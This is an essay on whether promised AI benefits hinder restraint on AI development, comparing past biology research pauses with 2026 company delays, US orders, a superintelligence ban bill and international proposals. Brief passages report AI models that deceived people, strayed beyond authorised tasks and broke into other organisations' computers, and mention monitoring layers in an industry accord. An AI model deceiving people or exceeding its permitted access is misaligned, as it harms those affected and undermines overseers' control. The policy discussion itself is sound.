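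The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 65% to 60%, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each of the two groups compared. They would need about 12,000 people in total to test whether the effect of a promise differs by five percentage points between people told that the benefits can wait and people told that they can't. Researchers should also vary whether the promise comes from an AI company or an independent scientist, and question people again some weeks later, because a pause would need support that withstands repeated promises.

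## Do promised benefits make companies and governments less willing to restrain AI?

Public support would not be enough to slow AI, because companies decide what to build and governments decide what to allow. In January 2026 Amodei argued, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes, that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. He put the money to be made at "literally trillions of dollars per year".

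The prize in that passage is mainly money and power. People may also resist limits on AI because they want the cures it could bring. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Others resist limits because they fear that China will get ahead, do not believe in the danger, or distrust regulators. All of these motives lead to weak rules, so weak rules alone do not show that Amodei is right. Past pauses on promising research help test his claim, because in those cases the motives did not all lead people to oppose limits.

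### Three pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. They hoped the method would yield cheap insulin and other medicines, and perhaps crops that needed less fertiliser. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but researchers appear to have complied.

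The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. For example, researchers could use weakened bacteria that would not survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the feared harms failed to appear.

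Hardly anyone was making money from the technique in 1974. Genentech, which first produced human insulin in bacteria, was not founded until 1976. Berg thought this lack of commercial interest mattered, and in a 2008 essay for *Nature* he advised scientists at public institutions to raise such concerns early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, which can make a virus deadlier or more contagious. Supporters of the research said it would help them spot dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special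 review for risky proposals.

Promised benefits weakened this pause. The rules allowed exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and officials eventually let ten of the 21 affected projects continue. When they lifted the pause, they again cited the research's value in fighting epidemics. The government still held back much of the work for three years, even though laboratories abroad could continue.

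Limits on human germline editing have lasted longest. Germline editing makes changes to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations inherit. It could prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and had broad public support. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. Also in December 2015, the US Congress barred regulators from considering trials of edited embryos, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none expressly allowed it.

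Despite the limits, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Governments kept the limits, partly because patients lose little from them. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Many people also object to altering descendants who cannot consent.

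The hope of cures did not prevent any of these pauses. That counts against a simple version of Amodei's claim, in which large benefits make restraint nearly impossible. But three well-known pauses are a biased sample, since failed attempts to pause research attract less attention. None of the three put much profit or military power at risk, and nobody expected the research to end most disease within a decade.

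### How much do investors stand to lose?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion, and the company raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the Associated Press reported.

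A rough calculation shows how far investors' interests could differ from everyone else's. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year, and a one-year pause pushes all of a company's profits back by a year. The pause then reduces the company's value by about 9%, or $127 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would make the shares worthless. If *p* is the chance of avoiding one without a pause, and the pause raises that chance by Δ, the shares gain from it only when

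(*p* + Δ)/1.1 > *p*, so Δ > 0.1*p*.

A pause could benefit the public but lower an AI company's share price. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, a pause has to raise it above 88% to increase the value of the shares. If the chance is already 95%, even removing all the risk would lower their value. Carlsmith estimates that society as a whole gains from a year's delay if it cuts the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. The share price calculation exaggerates the conflict, because companies could keep selling existing products during a pause and shareholders would also want to avoid being killed in a catastrophe.

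Investors who favour rapid AI development tend to defend it by citing the lives it could save rather than the financial returns. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and compared the deaths to murder. His claim leaves out the deaths that rapid development might cause. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so his position is consistent with either a sincere hope for cures or an interest in profit.

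### What have companies given up?

OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though no law required it to. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model because the model fell short on safety. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

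OpenAI gave up fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1. It had released an earlier Astra model on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long for a better one. The day after the company shelved GPT-6.1, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

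Anthropic has accepted longer delays, putting off the first stage of training its next model from November to January and now waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the training delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

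The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The Straits Times interprets the gap as a sign of investor pressure. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes the longer wait as a law, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors. A company worried only about competitors, and not about investors, would also choose a short wait for itself and a longer one for everyone. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not visibly punish the company, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

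*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta had earlier said it would "stop development" of AI it could not operate safely. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar pledges. The announcement accuses all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to honour them. That was too harsh even at the time, since OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But the companies chose the length of every delay themselves and can change their minds.

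### What has Washington required?

President Trump signed an order in June that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary framework. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI. Senior aides then persuaded him that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Lobbying probably weakened the order but did not prevent it.

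The same administration has also forced restraint on a leading AI company, even though it wanted to win the AI race. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

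- systems that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It allows for the measures to become law later. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The measures would make a company's safety work easier to check, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI.

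The officials who favoured this approach appealed to wealth, victory and dislike of regulation. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance had told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". At the United Nations, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and condemned a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

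### The bill to ban superintelligence

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Senator Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. His bill with Representative Greg Casar would make the ban permanent and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before public release. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

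Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced AI when their own leaders admit that they are losing control of it. Casar shows that a politician can hope for great benefits from AI and still support very strict limits. He says that he is excited about the "medical breakthroughs" it could bring, and that the bill would not pause all AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, might ban much more than its title suggests. It defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which existing models arguably do already. It would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out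 that the bill's sponsors said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill would prohibit the leading companies' existing models. People who broke it recklessly, not only those who did so on purpose, could be criminally liable.

Opposition to the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence is poor evidence that promised benefits have swayed its critics. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but he rejects a permanent ban that binds only one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.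 One of them, an OpenAI safety researcher, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

### Proposals from Amodei, Britain and the United Nations

Amodei's proposals grew stricter during 2026. In June, he compared advanced AI to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and asked for compulsory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.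 He wrote that Anthropic had asked mainly for openness in 2023 and 2024 because nobody then knew enough about the risks to write such rules well.

In November Amodei added legal limits on speed, including a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next. He still opposes a pause, partly because of AI's "great benefits", but those benefits have not led him to oppose regulation.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. He has indicated that international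 principles should come before a British law on AI.

A week earlier the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. Six countries and ten companies had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but neither the United States nor China signed it. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

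| Measure | What it asks for | Whom it binds now |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | No company, since the framework is voluntary |
| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies, by promise only |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Nobody unless it becomes law |
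| Amodei's proposals | Testing, power to block releases, speed limits | Nobody, though Anthropic follows a weaker speed limit |
| Burnham's compact | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Nobody, since countries have not agreed to it |
| Guterres's call | A global framework within a year | Nobody |

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Anthropic continues to build more capable models, and disbelief in the danger cannot explain why. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has issued similar warnings elsewhere.

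Disbelief better explains why governments did so little at first. In his June essay, Amodei recalled that AI had looked like a mundane technology, so he and others found it hard to convince policymakers that it needed more than a hands-off approach. His "glittering prize" argument implies that governments should become less willing to restrain AI as it becomes more valuable. If disbelief is the obstacle, they should instead become more willing as evidence of danger builds up. In 2026 AI companies became far more valuable and their models caused more alarming incidents. Politicians and some executives asked for stricter rules, which fits the second prediction better. But Washington passed almost no binding law, so the prize may still matter when officials choose between strict rules and weak ones.

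The companies' own statements give some support to the view that they resist a pause because they fear rivals. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Someone who opposed a pause only because it would delay cures would also oppose a joint one, since patients would wait just as long. But an executive risks little by promising a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

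Fear of China explains Trump's position less well. A government that refused to slow down only because China might overtake it should welcome an agreement binding both countries. Yet The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down calls for cooperation after meeting President Xi Jinping, although the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He may believe that China would cheat, but he also told the United Nations that America was ahead "by a lot" and would stay there, which suggests that he values winning for its own sake. Sanders thinks Trump is "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown", though Sanders is a political opponent.

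A general distrust of regulation does not fully explain Trump's policy either. In May 2025 he ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy. Virologists offer much less money and strategic value than AI companies. The comparison is imperfect, because stopping government grants is easier than restricting private companies, and many Americans suspected that a laboratory accident had caused Covid-19.

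Hopes for cures and profit are the hardest to separate, because companies would sell the cures. The biology cases suggest that profit matters more. In all three, scientists promised important medical benefits but little money was at stake, and the pauses held. For AI, the cut in review time from 90 days to 30 in the June order also suggests commercial pressure, since a three-month review would hardly have delayed any cure. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because the benefits promised from AI are far larger than those in the biology cases, and industry objections can also reflect real costs or fear of competitors.

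Amodei's claim is more convincing about money and power than about cures, and it exaggerates how hard it is to restrain AI. OpenAI held back a finished model, Anthropic delayed training, and the Commerce Department forced a withdrawal. These restraints lasted only weeks, though, while biologists accepted years of restraint on gain-of-function research.

Casar's skinny bill could provide a better test. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Parekh, though Trump could still veto a bill. A limit on self-improvement alone would let companies keep selling existing AI and using it in medical research. People mainly worried about losing today's benefits should find such a limit easier to accept than the Sanders–Casar ban, while those determined to win the race to superintelligence should oppose both. If American companies supported the limit only when it also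 bound China, that would suggest they feared rivals. If they opposed it even then, the more likely explanations would be profit or a belief that only superintelligence can deliver the cures.
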